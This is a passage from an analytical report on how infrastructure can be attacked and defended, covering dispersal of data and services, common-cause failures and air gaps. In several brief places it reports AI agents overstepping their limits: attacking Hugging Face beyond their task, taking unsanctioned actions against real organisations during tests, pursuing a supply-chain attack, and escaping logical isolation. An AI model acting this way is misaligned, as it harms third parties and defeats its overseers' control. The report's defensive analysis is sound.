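That last difference matters a great deal when a model fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts. On a range it can keep trying, and five attempts give it an 83 percent chance of at least one success. At a real plant, suppose that half of its failures alert an operator, who shuts it out for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

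0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 46 percent,

where 0.35 is the chance that an attempt fails and raises the alarm. A plant with good monitoring could push this much lower. But an attacker who would be satisfied with any plant could try a hundred similar ones and expect about 46 successes, unless the first alarm led the others to close the same hole.

In a newer test on a live system, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform in 2026. The models found and exploited critical flaws that its engineers had not known about, and the most capable ones chained flaws together to reach data they should not have seen. Some of the work relied on the platform's source code, which an outsider would rarely have, though an embedded adversary might. The test was also on a cloud platform, so its results may not apply to systems such as power stations. AISI said in May that it was building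 ranges with active defences, but by late October 2026 its publications list included no announcement of results from one.

#### Learning the plant

Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm spent five months breaking in and another fourteen learning its targets' systems. If a model had made the break-in ten times faster, the total would have fallen only from 19 months to 14.5. If it had also halved the learning time, the total would have fallen to 7.5 months. Whether AI relaxes the trilemma for physical sabotage therefore depends mostly on how quickly it can learn an unfamiliar plant.

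Some industrial controllers put up little resistance to an intruder because their owners have left them open to the internet. Since at least March 2026, American agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran that reaches such controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The hackers don't need a software flaw. They install the manufacturer's own configuration program and use it to connect to the controllers, which accept the connection. The FBI found that they had copied project files and falsified the readings on operators' screens.

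Falsifying a reading can mislead an operator, but wrecking a plant takes knowledge of the process, such as which valve matters and which safety device will activate. Those copied project files could help the hackers learn this. Industrial firms also often put their OT problems to public AI models, and the security company Kaspersky expects attackers eventually to exploit the knowledge that builds up there. For now, attempts on real plants still sometimes fail. In the spring of 2025, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden. The Swedish government disclosed the attack only in April 2026, according to the SANS Institute, a training company.

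#### A new way to lose control

AI could also weaken an attacker's control over its own operation. Maschmeyer compares malware that gets out of control to a spy who turns erratic or defects, and an AI agent can fail in a similar way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone beyond their task, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise it.

AISI had the same trouble during a routine cyber test in 2026, when agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A state that sends such agents into a rival's grid might gain speed but lose control over when the attack starts. That would be a serious drawback if it needed the power to fail on a particular night. It should not reassure the defender, because an agent that strikes too early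 still does damage.

### Attackers who went through ordinary commerce

Maschmeyer's later book argues that cyber operations are often less effective than older forms of subversion, according to a review in Lawfare. Three recent operations show what the older forms can do when the attacker hides weapons among ordinary goods. Much of the information below comes from the governments that carried out the operations, which had reason to make them look impressive.

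| Operation | Preparation | Distance bypassed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon, September 2024 | About 2 years for the pagers and 10 for the radios | Little, since the countries share a border | Killed about 40 people and wounded more than 3,000 |
| Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases, 1 June 2025 | About 18 months | More than 4,000 km to the farthest base | Hit 41 aircraft by Ukraine's count, or up to 20 by an American estimate |
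| Israel's drones launched inside Iran, 13 June 2025 | Months of smuggling and reportedly years of planning | About 1,600 km to Tehran | Hit air defences and missile launchers, with no separate count |

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had turned to pagers because Israel could track mobile phones, but the switch gave Israel a new way to reach its members. Two retired Israeli intelligence officers told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in December 2024 that Israel had set up front companies and sold Hezbollah about 5,000 pagers with explosives inside. A saleswoman whom Hezbollah already knew, and who did not know about the explosives, helped to sell them. The pagers passed through normal trade, and Hezbollah's members carried them into their homes and offices.

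Ukraine's agents hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. Drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, took them close to the air bases. The roofs then opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russia's own mobile phone network. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route.

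Russia had kept the bombers thousands of kilometres from the front, counting on distance to protect them. A small drone can fly only a few dozen kilometres, but a lorry could carry it the rest of the way on public roads. American officials told Reuters that the attack had destroyed about ten aircraft. Russia can't replace them because it no longer builds those types of bomber, whereas Ukrainian staff were able to restore power after the 2015 blackout. Yet Ukraine took about as long to prepare its attack as Sandworm took to prepare the blackout.

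Israeli agents smuggled drone parts and weapons into Iran and set up a base near Tehran. As Israeli aircraft approached on 13 June, the agents struck air defences and missile launchers from the ground. The air force was bombing similar targets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the drones did.

These operations also faced the trilemma. They were all slow, and a single curious customs officer or customer could have exposed any of them. Press reports citing American officials said that Israel set off the pagers when it did because Hezbollah had begun to suspect them. Control was also imperfect, and the dead included children.

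Each operation also needed people on the ground or in the supply chain to set up companies, pack explosives, rent premises and drive lorries. That need still slows an AI adversary that has no state behind it, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the saleswoman didn't know whom she was working for, and apparently the lorry drivers didn't either. An AI system with money could place orders and hire couriers online in the same way. Nobody has documented one doing so for an attack of this kind, and someone would still have to build the bombs.

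### When depth works against the defender

Distance slows the side that has to cross it, which is the defender when the attacker is already inside and the defender's troops are far from the fighting.

Kallberg (2019), in *After a cyberattack, the waiting is the hardest part*, applies this to the United States. Most American forces are based at home and have to reach a port before they can cross an ocean. Once they land in Hamburg or Amsterdam, eastern Poland is about as far away as Chicago is from New York. An adversary that disrupts railways and ports on the way could use the delay to seize territory and make it too hard to win back, which military planners call a *fait accompli*. Even a partly successful attack could leave soldiers at one port and their equipment at another.

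Suppose a unit has to pass ten points on its way, such as rail junctions, cranes and customs systems, and that each has a 95 percent chance of working on the day. The chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent.

A unit that had to pass only two such points would get through about 90 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the points fail independently, but if all ten depend on the same scheduling software, one fault can stop the whole route.

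If Germany had been able to stop trains remotely in 1941, the Soviet factories being moved east would have been stranded in the path of its army.

Kallberg was writing about a future war, and the disruption documented so far falls far short of his scenario. In January 2022, the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, said they had encrypted state railway servers to slow Russian troops heading to Ukraine's border. Ticket sales suffered, but no public evidence shows how long any troops were delayed. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland stopped about twenty trains by broadcasting an emergency-stop signal over an unprotected radio channel, and service resumed within hours.

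Adversaries have also gained the kind of access that a larger attack would need. In May 2025, the United States and allied governments reported that Russian military intelligence had broken into Western logistics companies and cameras at border crossings to track aid moving towards Ukraine. This was spying, but an attacker could also use train schedules and cargo lists to choose which trains to stop. Volt Typhoon's access to transport companies and networks on Guam could help China delay American forces in a war.

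Kallberg doubted that an adversary could attack every kind of critical infrastructure at once, because its capacity for cyberattacks is limited. He also thought that widespread hardship would strengthen the public's will to fight, as German bombing did in Britain in 1940. He therefore urged the United States to start by protecting the systems that matter most in a war, rather than spread its defences over everything that hackers probe in peacetime. AI may increase an adversary's capacity by letting the same hackers attack more places. But the ports and rail lines that an army needs are few enough to list, and their operators can practise moving a brigade with the scheduling computers switched off.

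## Does spreading data and services over many places help?

When a country depends on a few ports and rail lines, defenders know what to protect, but an attacker can identify the same targets. Spreading the work over more places makes the loss of any one matter less. This is hard to do with ports but much easier with data, because copies cost little and can be stored in another country.

In his article proposing that depth be measured in data and computing power, Herzinger argues for spreading data and services over many places. He defines digital strategic depth as a state's ability to sustain, regenerate and project military, governmental and economic power during disruptions to its digital infrastructure. He works for Microsoft, which sells the kind of cloud service he recommends, and he discloses this direct commercial interest. His examples therefore need checking against other sources.

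He wants states to build dispersion, elasticity and optionality. Dispersion means deliberately placing data and equipment in different areas, under different legal systems and on different infrastructure. For example, a tax office might keep copies of its register in three countries. Elasticity is the ability to move work and add computing power elsewhere. The tax office has it if a data centre in one country can take over the processing of tax returns when the data centre in another burns down. Optionality is the freedom to switch to another provider when the current one fails, raises its prices or falls under a hostile law.

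Herzinger cites a planned cloud purchase by the US military, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, as a model. Each provider would need data centres at least 400 miles (about 640 km) apart, on separate power grids.

### Ukraine moves its records abroad

Ukraine moved government systems abroad while Russia was attacking it. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings a week before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, because the law kept state data out of the public cloud. Parliament changed the law on 17 February. An early Russian cruise missile attack hit a government data centre. Within ten weeks, officials working with Microsoft had moved many of the central government's most important systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

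Amazon also helped Ukraine copy records out of the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) recounts that on the day of the invasion, Amazon executive Liam Maxwell met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the most essential records, including the population register, land ownership, tax payments and bank records. Amazon flew suitcase-sized storage units, each holding up to 80 terabytes, from Dublin to Kraków. Ukrainians carried them over the border, filled them with data and sent them back.

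By December 2022 the newspaper put the data moved at 10 million gigabytes, enough to fill 125 units, and the cost at about $75 million. But dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*, which cites Ukraine's digital ministry, describes the 10 million gigabytes as storage space on offer, so less data may have been moved. In October 2026, Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* put the total at more than 15 million gigabytes, from over 60 Ukrainian public bodies.

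Microsoft says dispersal is one reason Russian missiles and data-wiping software had little effect on the Ukrainian government's work. That is plausible, but the company is describing the benefits of its own product. The transfer took the records out of missile range, but it also moved them from the ministries' own networks, which Russian hackers were attacking, to systems with different software and administrators. Nobody has separated the benefit of distance from the benefit of new management, which matters more against an intruder already inside a ministry.

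Ukraine also had warning. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was clear by January 2022 that Russia planned to attack. An embedded adversary might give no warning, so a state would have to make its copies in peacetime.

Estonia keeps backup copies of ten essential databases, including the population and land registers, on government servers in a Luxembourg data centre. It calls this a data embassy. Under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017, the servers have protection similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities can't enter or search them without Estonia's permission. If Russia occupied Tallinn, which is only about 200 km from the Russian border, Estonia would still have a record of who owned every house. But if an intruder altered the land register in Tallinn and nobody noticed before the next backup, the altered version would go to Luxembourg too.

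### Data centres under fire

Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times in 2022 that "you can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile," and events in 2026 have shown how far that is true.

Amazon divides a cloud region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to back one another up. The zones in a region are typically within about 100 km of one another, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026). That is far enough apart to keep a fire or power cut in one zone from affecting the others. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three UAE zones went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The same article reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considered this the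 first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

Standard recovery plans assumed the loss of one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that Amazon leaves it to customers to keep copies further away. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Customers who stayed waited a long time, and at the end of April Amazon's status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

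In September, Amazon said it could not recover customer data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, which was more than the design could withstand. Amazon added that most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Herzinger had written in July that the concept "still held under fire", because providers moved work out of the target area. Amazon's later statement partly supports this. Customers with a copy in another region recovered, but those who relied on the zones to back one another up could lose everything. The UAE is now considering spreading a planned AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). An attacker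 would then need more drones to destroy the campus, but Iran could still reach every site.

Kyiv is a closer comparison because several data centres in the city were attacked in the same week. Russian forces hit a Datagroup site on 25 September 2026, and the company said backup sites kept all its services running, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). A strike the next day forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air. A third, Parkovyi, permanently lost its site but said it had its clients' data at backup sites in the European Union, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026).

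These are the companies' own accounts, and the buildings may have suffered different amounts of damage. But the accounts fit what Anatolii Frolenkov, a Ukrainian internet engineer, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. He says that duplicate equipment elsewhere limits the harm, but is so expensive that many providers go without it.

#### Spare capacity runs out

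Ukraine's retaliation showed a limit to elasticity. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites and warned that customers might not be able to add capacity (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the third, it described its remaining infrastructure as unstable and told customers to consider recovery plans that didn't rely solely on switching between parts of Yandex Cloud (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

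Suppose a company has six equal data centres, each running at 60 percent of capacity. If it loses one, the other five have to run at

0.60 × 6/5 = 72 percent.

If the company loses three sites, the rest would have to run at 120 percent of capacity, so it must turn work away. To survive the loss of half its sites without cutting service, the company can never use more than half its capacity.

Some Yandex customers kept their backups in the same place as the originals. The owner of a dating app with 8,000 users said he could not reach his backup database because it was also in Yandex Cloud (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). Yandex arranged for rival Russian providers to take on affected customers, which gave them some alternatives. Copies abroad might have been safer still, but according to Infobae, Russian military bloggers complained that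 the country's 2019 "sovereign internet" law makes it difficult to keep them there. Ukraine had removed a similar obstacle a week before the invasion.

Yandex said it restored most of its important cloud services within days by using other sites, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026).

#### Two fires in South Korea

Data centres can fail in the same way in peacetime. Herzinger says fires at South Korean data centres in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services, though this fits the second fire better than the first. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon stopped 647 public systems. It also destroyed an online drive with 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government had no copy elsewhere.

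The 2022 fire mainly affected Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messaging app. Kakao needed more than five days to restore everything. It had copies of its data at other sites, but a government inquiry found that the tools for switching to those copies were only in the building that caught fire.

### Copies that fail together

Missiles and fires destroy what is near them. Malware and faulty software updates can reach any computer that accepts them, in any country.

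The NotPetya malware hit private firms as well as Ukraine's government. One was Maersk, the Danish shipping company, on 27 June 2017. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, an office in Odesa had installed M.E.Doc, the infected accounting program, on a single computer, and the malware spread from there through Maersk's worldwide network.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold the list of users and decide what each may do. They were in different countries and constantly copied one another, so any one could replace the rest. Nobody had planned for all of them to fail at once. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

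The surviving server held several hundred gigabytes, and the connection from Ghana was too slow to send them to the recovery team in England. None of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. With that copy, Maersk could begin to rebuild its network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

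By any ordinary measure, Maersk was well dispersed. What saved it was a disconnected copy that existed by accident.

In July 2024 a larger failure happened without any attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects. The computers crashed, tried to restart and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

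CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers crashed within moments of loading the file, and those that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file, which required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of Windows systems running its software were working again after six days. A deliberate attack through the same channel could have taken much longer to repair, because staff might also have had to look for an intruder and check that the replacement file was safe.

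### How much do extra sites help?

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect of a shared cause. They call it the beta-factor model, and they first used it for safety equipment in nuclear power stations. Let *p* be the chance that any one site fails in a given year, and *β* the share of those failures with a cause that disables every site at once. The chance that all *n* sites fail is then about

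*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every site fails for a separate reason.

Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of failing and 5 percent of failures have a shared cause. For three sites, the result is

0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)³ = 0.005 + 0.00086 ≈ 0.59 percent.

For ten sites, the second term shrinks almost to nothing, but the first stays the same:

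0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50 percent.

Seven extra sites have reduced the risk by only about 15 percent. If the sites were fully independent, the same seven would have cut it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *β*.

| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | One site | Three sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
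| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 171 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Three sites with a *β* of 0.01 are less than half as likely to fail together as ten sites with a *β* of 0.05. A defender who already has a few sites will usually gain more by making them different from each other than by adding more sites.

The figures are illustrative, and the model overstates the benefit of dispersal in two ways. It counts only the loss of every site, but Yandex was in serious trouble with about half of its sites still untouched. It also treats *β* as a fixed number, estimated from records of past accidents, whereas an embedded adversary deliberately looks for a shared cause of failure. If the adversary finds one administrator's account that controls all ten sites, *β* is close to 1 for that attack, and the ten sites are no safer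 than one. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a single stolen credential to gain control of several clusters of machines.

### Making the copies different

Running a mix of software is the most direct way to lower *β*. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only Windows computers, so an organisation that ran half its services on Linux kept that half. But such an organisation needs staff who understand both systems, and it has to test and install two sets of security updates. Two systems also contain more flaws than one, which gives an intruder more ways into at least one of them.

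Software from different teams is also less independent than it looks. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, since programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI coding tools could make this worse if separate teams get their code from the same model.

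Separate administration means that no single account, and ideally no single team, can change every site. This would have helped Maersk, because NotPetya collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach others. It requires more staff and slows work, since an urgent security update has to go through several teams. It also does not protect against a failure at a shared supplier, since CrowdStrike's customers all received the same file even though they had no administrator in common.

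Herzinger recommends contracts with several cloud providers, which would separate both software and administration. He also wants governments to describe their systems in code, so that they can quickly destroy a compromised system and build a new one elsewhere. That would make rebuilding much faster, but the files that describe the system, and the account that runs them, would become a shared cause of failure. If an intruder changed those files, rebuilding would reproduce the changes in the new system.

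An offline copy survives nearly any command sent over a network, as the server in Ghana did, but it is always out of date. A ministry that makes one each Sunday can lose up to seven days of records. Staff also have to practise restoring it, and a full restoration may take days. A patient intruder is a harder problem, because every backup made while it is inside may contain whatever it left behind. Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American networks for at least five years. To recover from an intrusion that long, the ministry would need copies of different ages and a way to tell which is the last clean one.

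Operators can also delay updates at some sites. If half of the machines running CrowdStrike's software had waited two hours to install its faulty update, the company would have withdrawn it before it reached them. But delays also leave known flaws open for longer, which becomes more dangerous as AI helps attackers exploit them faster.

### Missiles, thieves and intruders

Dispersal works well against an attacker who has to destroy places one at a time. It helps against missiles, fires and floods, and against an invading army that seizes a government building. Most of Herzinger's evidence concerns threats of this kind. Ukraine's records survived, and Amazon customers that kept a distant copy recovered. Dispersal is harder to apply to factories, because a state can't copy them quickly.

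Theft becomes easier. An attacker who wants to destroy a register has to reach every copy, but one who wants to read it needs only one. If each site has an independent 10 percent chance of a break-in, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of three is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent,

and for ten sites it is about 65 percent. Encryption reduces the harm if the key is somewhere else, but then the defender has to protect the key and keep copies of that as well.

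Dispersal can help or hurt against an adversary that wants to disrupt services, depending on how much the sites differ. If ten sites have different software and administrators, an intruder has to learn and enter ten systems, and each attempt could expose it. If the sites are identical, the intruder has ten places to break in and can use the same method on all of them. Ten identical sites also take longer to search than one after an alarm, which makes the first test harder to pass. The second test gets harder too, because all ten may need rebuilding at once.

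Another weakness of copies abroad is that a country loses access to them if it responds to an intrusion by cutting its outside links. Ukraine could use its records in foreign data centres because its connections to the rest of Europe kept working. Until it reconnects, a country that has cut its links can use its data only if it has kept another copy at home, possibly in a cloud region built to run without outside links.

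## How well do air gaps hold?

A cloud region or power station with no outside links still needs new software, replacement parts and people to maintain it. Anything that crosses the gap can bring in an intruder. How well the gap holds depends on what enforces it and on how the operator handles deliveries.

### Degrees of separation

Logical isolation is the weakest form, and the one that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

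A one-way data link is stronger. It uses a data diode, a device that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other only a sensor. Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, points out that a diode still works if someone misconfigures or takes over the software around it.

A water company that points its data diode outwards can send pump readings to head office, and an intruder at head office can't send a command back. But the company then needs another way to bring in software updates. If it points the diode inwards, updates can enter and stolen data can't leave over the link, but a malicious update can enter too. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, claims that an inward-pointing diode would have blocked the July attack at every stage. The claim is plausible for the escape, since the agents got out through a service that carried data both ways.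 But an inward-pointing diode gives little protection against sabotage, because a saboteur only needs to get in.

A full air gap removes the network link, but staff still carry readings out and updates in, often on USB drives. Spare parts arrive with their own chips and software, and contractors bring laptops. The strictest sites scan drives on a separate machine, test parts before fitting them and send someone to watch the contractor.

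| Separation | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Logical isolation | Ordinary traffic from outside | An attacker who changes the settings or finds a service left open |
| One-way link | Network traffic in the blocked direction | Traffic in the other direction, and anything people carry in |
| Full air gap | All network traffic | Malware on drives, laptops and spare parts |
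| Air gap with controlled entry | Most infected drives and unapproved equipment | A trusted insider, or a supplier whose goods pass inspection |

Some supposedly air-gapped networks aren't isolated. Engineers who can't do their jobs on an isolated network set up workarounds such as mobile hotspots, and assessors typically find them, according to *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* from ISA, a professional body for automation engineers. *Firma řízená agenty*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, mentions a report on voting systems by the American agency CISA, which found that the air gap was often just an assumption and that testers took full control of the networks within hours or days.

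A real air gap blocks a common route of attack, through the office network. SANS's *ICS/OT Cybersecurity and AI* attributes nearly 40 percent of compromises of industrial control systems to threats that came in this way, though the figure is a few years old. An air gap does not stop threats that arrive on drives and laptops carried in by staff.

How often they do so matters. Suppose that one delivery in a thousand carries malware that the site's checks miss. The chance of at least one infection in a year with *n* deliveries is

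1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 1 percent for monthly deliveries, 5 percent for weekly ones and 31 percent for daily ones. AI may push operators towards the higher figures. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy expects software companies to release patches faster, and wants infrastructure operators to test and install them more often. An isolated plant can wait longer than a connected one, since nobody can reach its flaws over a network. But any malware that does get in will then find more of them open.

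### A worm in the Pentagon's classified networks

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed that a program called Agent.btz was trying to contact its controllers from inside the US military's classified networks. It had spread from computer to computer on thumb drives. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response — and debate over dealing with threats* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that it had infected the networks for both secret material and top-secret intelligence. A Finnish security company had seen it on a NATO government's military computers four months earlier.

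In the official account, *Defending a New Domain*, Deputy Secretary of Defence Lynn (2010) wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Former officials told Nakashima that the person who brought it in had probably used a drive at a public internet kiosk and then at work. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the first one.

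Some of the officers who cleaned up the infection doubted that spies were behind it. Shachtman (2010) notes in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn agreed that Agent.btz was not the most capable threat, but thought this made the breach more worrying.

The Agent.btz worm got into the classified networks even though they were nearly air-gapped, with only very thin connections to the internet. The separation may still have stopped it from sending secrets out, since officials found no evidence that it had contacted its controllers or sent them any documents. But they couldn't tell how long the worm had been there, so this doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

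The NSA took a few days to judge the breach serious. Its director heard the news on the afternoon of Friday 24 October, and 22 hours later his staff were testing a way to order the worm to shut itself down. Removing it took nearly 14 months. Staff had to take infected machines offline one at a time and wipe their disks, and after over a month the general in charge still could not find out how many computers he had. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) puts the department's total at 15,000 networks and 7 million devices.

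The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The ban strengthened the air gap but made the network less useful, which can lead people to set up unofficial hotspots.

### Stuxnet

Unlike Agent.btz, which needed instructions from outside to steal anything, Stuxnet could do its damage without them. The worm, discovered in 2010, was built to wreck centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where an air gap separated the control systems from the internet. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

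Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* explains that engineers often program industrial controllers from Windows computers with no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. The attackers could not count on sending commands to such a machine, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the malware. This required them to know the plant's equipment in detail beforehand.

How Stuxnet crossed the air gap remains uncertain, but in each account below, a person with a reason to be there carried it in. Symantec labels its own reconstruction speculation. In iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, a Symantec researcher guesses that someone persuaded an operator or engineer to bring in an infected drive. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* quotes an analysis that attributes the infection to contractors, who had legitimate access and weaker security than the plant. In 2019 the journalists Kim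 Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The attackers had spent about five years on the project. Because they couldn't contact machines behind the air gap, they let later versions spread by themselves, which gave them less control over where the code went. By September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers around the world. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, an earlier and more complex attack routine stayed hidden for years, while the simpler one that followed was discovered comparatively soon.

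An air gap therefore worsens Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet still damaged machines that Iran had worked hard to isolate.

### What other malware has crossed air gaps?

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap. Researchers have shown in laboratories that data can also leak from isolated computers in less obvious ways, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using any of them.

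ESET classed all 17 pieces of malware as spying tools, though it noted sabotage functions in at least one. About half could only send information out. Their makers could not update them or give them new orders once they were inside, so they did a fixed job, usually reconnaissance and file theft. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. In rarer cases, the evidence pointed to a collaborator on site who prepared the drive and collected the results.

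TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later case in which GoldenJackal, a spying group, also used USB drives to steal data from isolated government systems.

The record favours defenders less than it appears to, because the 17 are only those that somebody found and published. Security companies learn about new malware from reports that their products send back, and products on an isolated network send none. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them. On the first test, an air gap slows the attacker but can also delay detection.

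Still, operators can start with USB drives, since all 17 malware frameworks ESET studied relied on them to cross air gaps. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning drives before use, and regularly checking the isolated machines for malware. Attackers who could no longer use USB drives would look for another way in, but no other route is known to have worked for all 17.

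If an engineer carries a USB drive into a plant and back out once a week, an intruder could send one batch of commands and receive one batch of results each week. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made about 163 recorded actions an hour. If each action had depended on the result of the previous one, that hour of work would have taken more than three years by USB drive.

An AI adversary could avoid the wait if the model itself crossed the gap. VIDIZMO, a company that sells AI software for isolated networks, cites research in which models with 175 billion weights lost little quality when stored at half a byte per weight. Such a model takes up

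175 billion × 0.5 bytes = 87.5 gigabytes,

which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An ordinary control-room computer would not have enough fast memory to run it. None of the malware in ESET's review carried a model of this kind, and the obstacle is smaller at a site that has bought powerful hardware to run its own AI.

### Air-gapped clouds for governments

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell governments cloud services that run with no connection to the internet or to the companies' commercial clouds. Amazon opened the first for American intelligence agencies in 2014. It later added a second region for top-secret work more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) from the first, so the service is dispersed as well as air-gapped.

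An air-gapped cloud region has its own buildings, servers, user accounts and encryption keys, and in the United States the people who run it need security clearances. Google also sells a version that a government can install in its own data centre and run with its own staff or a contractor's.

The region's supply chain is much less separate from the commercial one. Its servers come from largely the same manufacturers, and its software comes from the same engineers, few of whom have clearances. New versions reach the isolated region after extra checks, often months after commercial customers get them. The delay inconveniences users, but it gives the provider time to notice a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in commercial use first. It protects less against well-hidden malicious code, which may cause no symptoms in the commercial version.

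Staff are a weak point in less isolated government clouds too. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Americans with clearances entered the commands for them but often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, so this was not a breach of an air-gapped region. Microsoft ended the practice after the report. A similar problem could arise wherever staff with access know less than the outsiders advising them.

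American intelligence agencies and the armed forces remain the main users of air-gapped clouds in 2026. The Pentagon can buy from all four companies under contracts signed in 2022 and worth up to $9 billion. NATO agreed in 2025 to use Google's version at its analysis and training centre in Poland. Germany's armed forces have ordered two Google installations due by the end of 2027, and Amazon is building a top-secret cloud for Australia on a similar schedule. No breach of an air-gapped region is publicly known, though an owner might not announce one. The Pentagon took almost two years to officially acknowledge Agent.btz.

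### An intruder who was there first

Cutting a link does not stop hostile code that can act without orders, as Stuxnet could. If the code is built to act when it loses contact, cutting the link triggers it.

This is a practical concern because Volt Typhoon spent years inside American infrastructure. If an operator disconnected its network in a crisis, the hackers would lose access, but the accounts they had stolen, any changes they had made, and perhaps their tools would remain.

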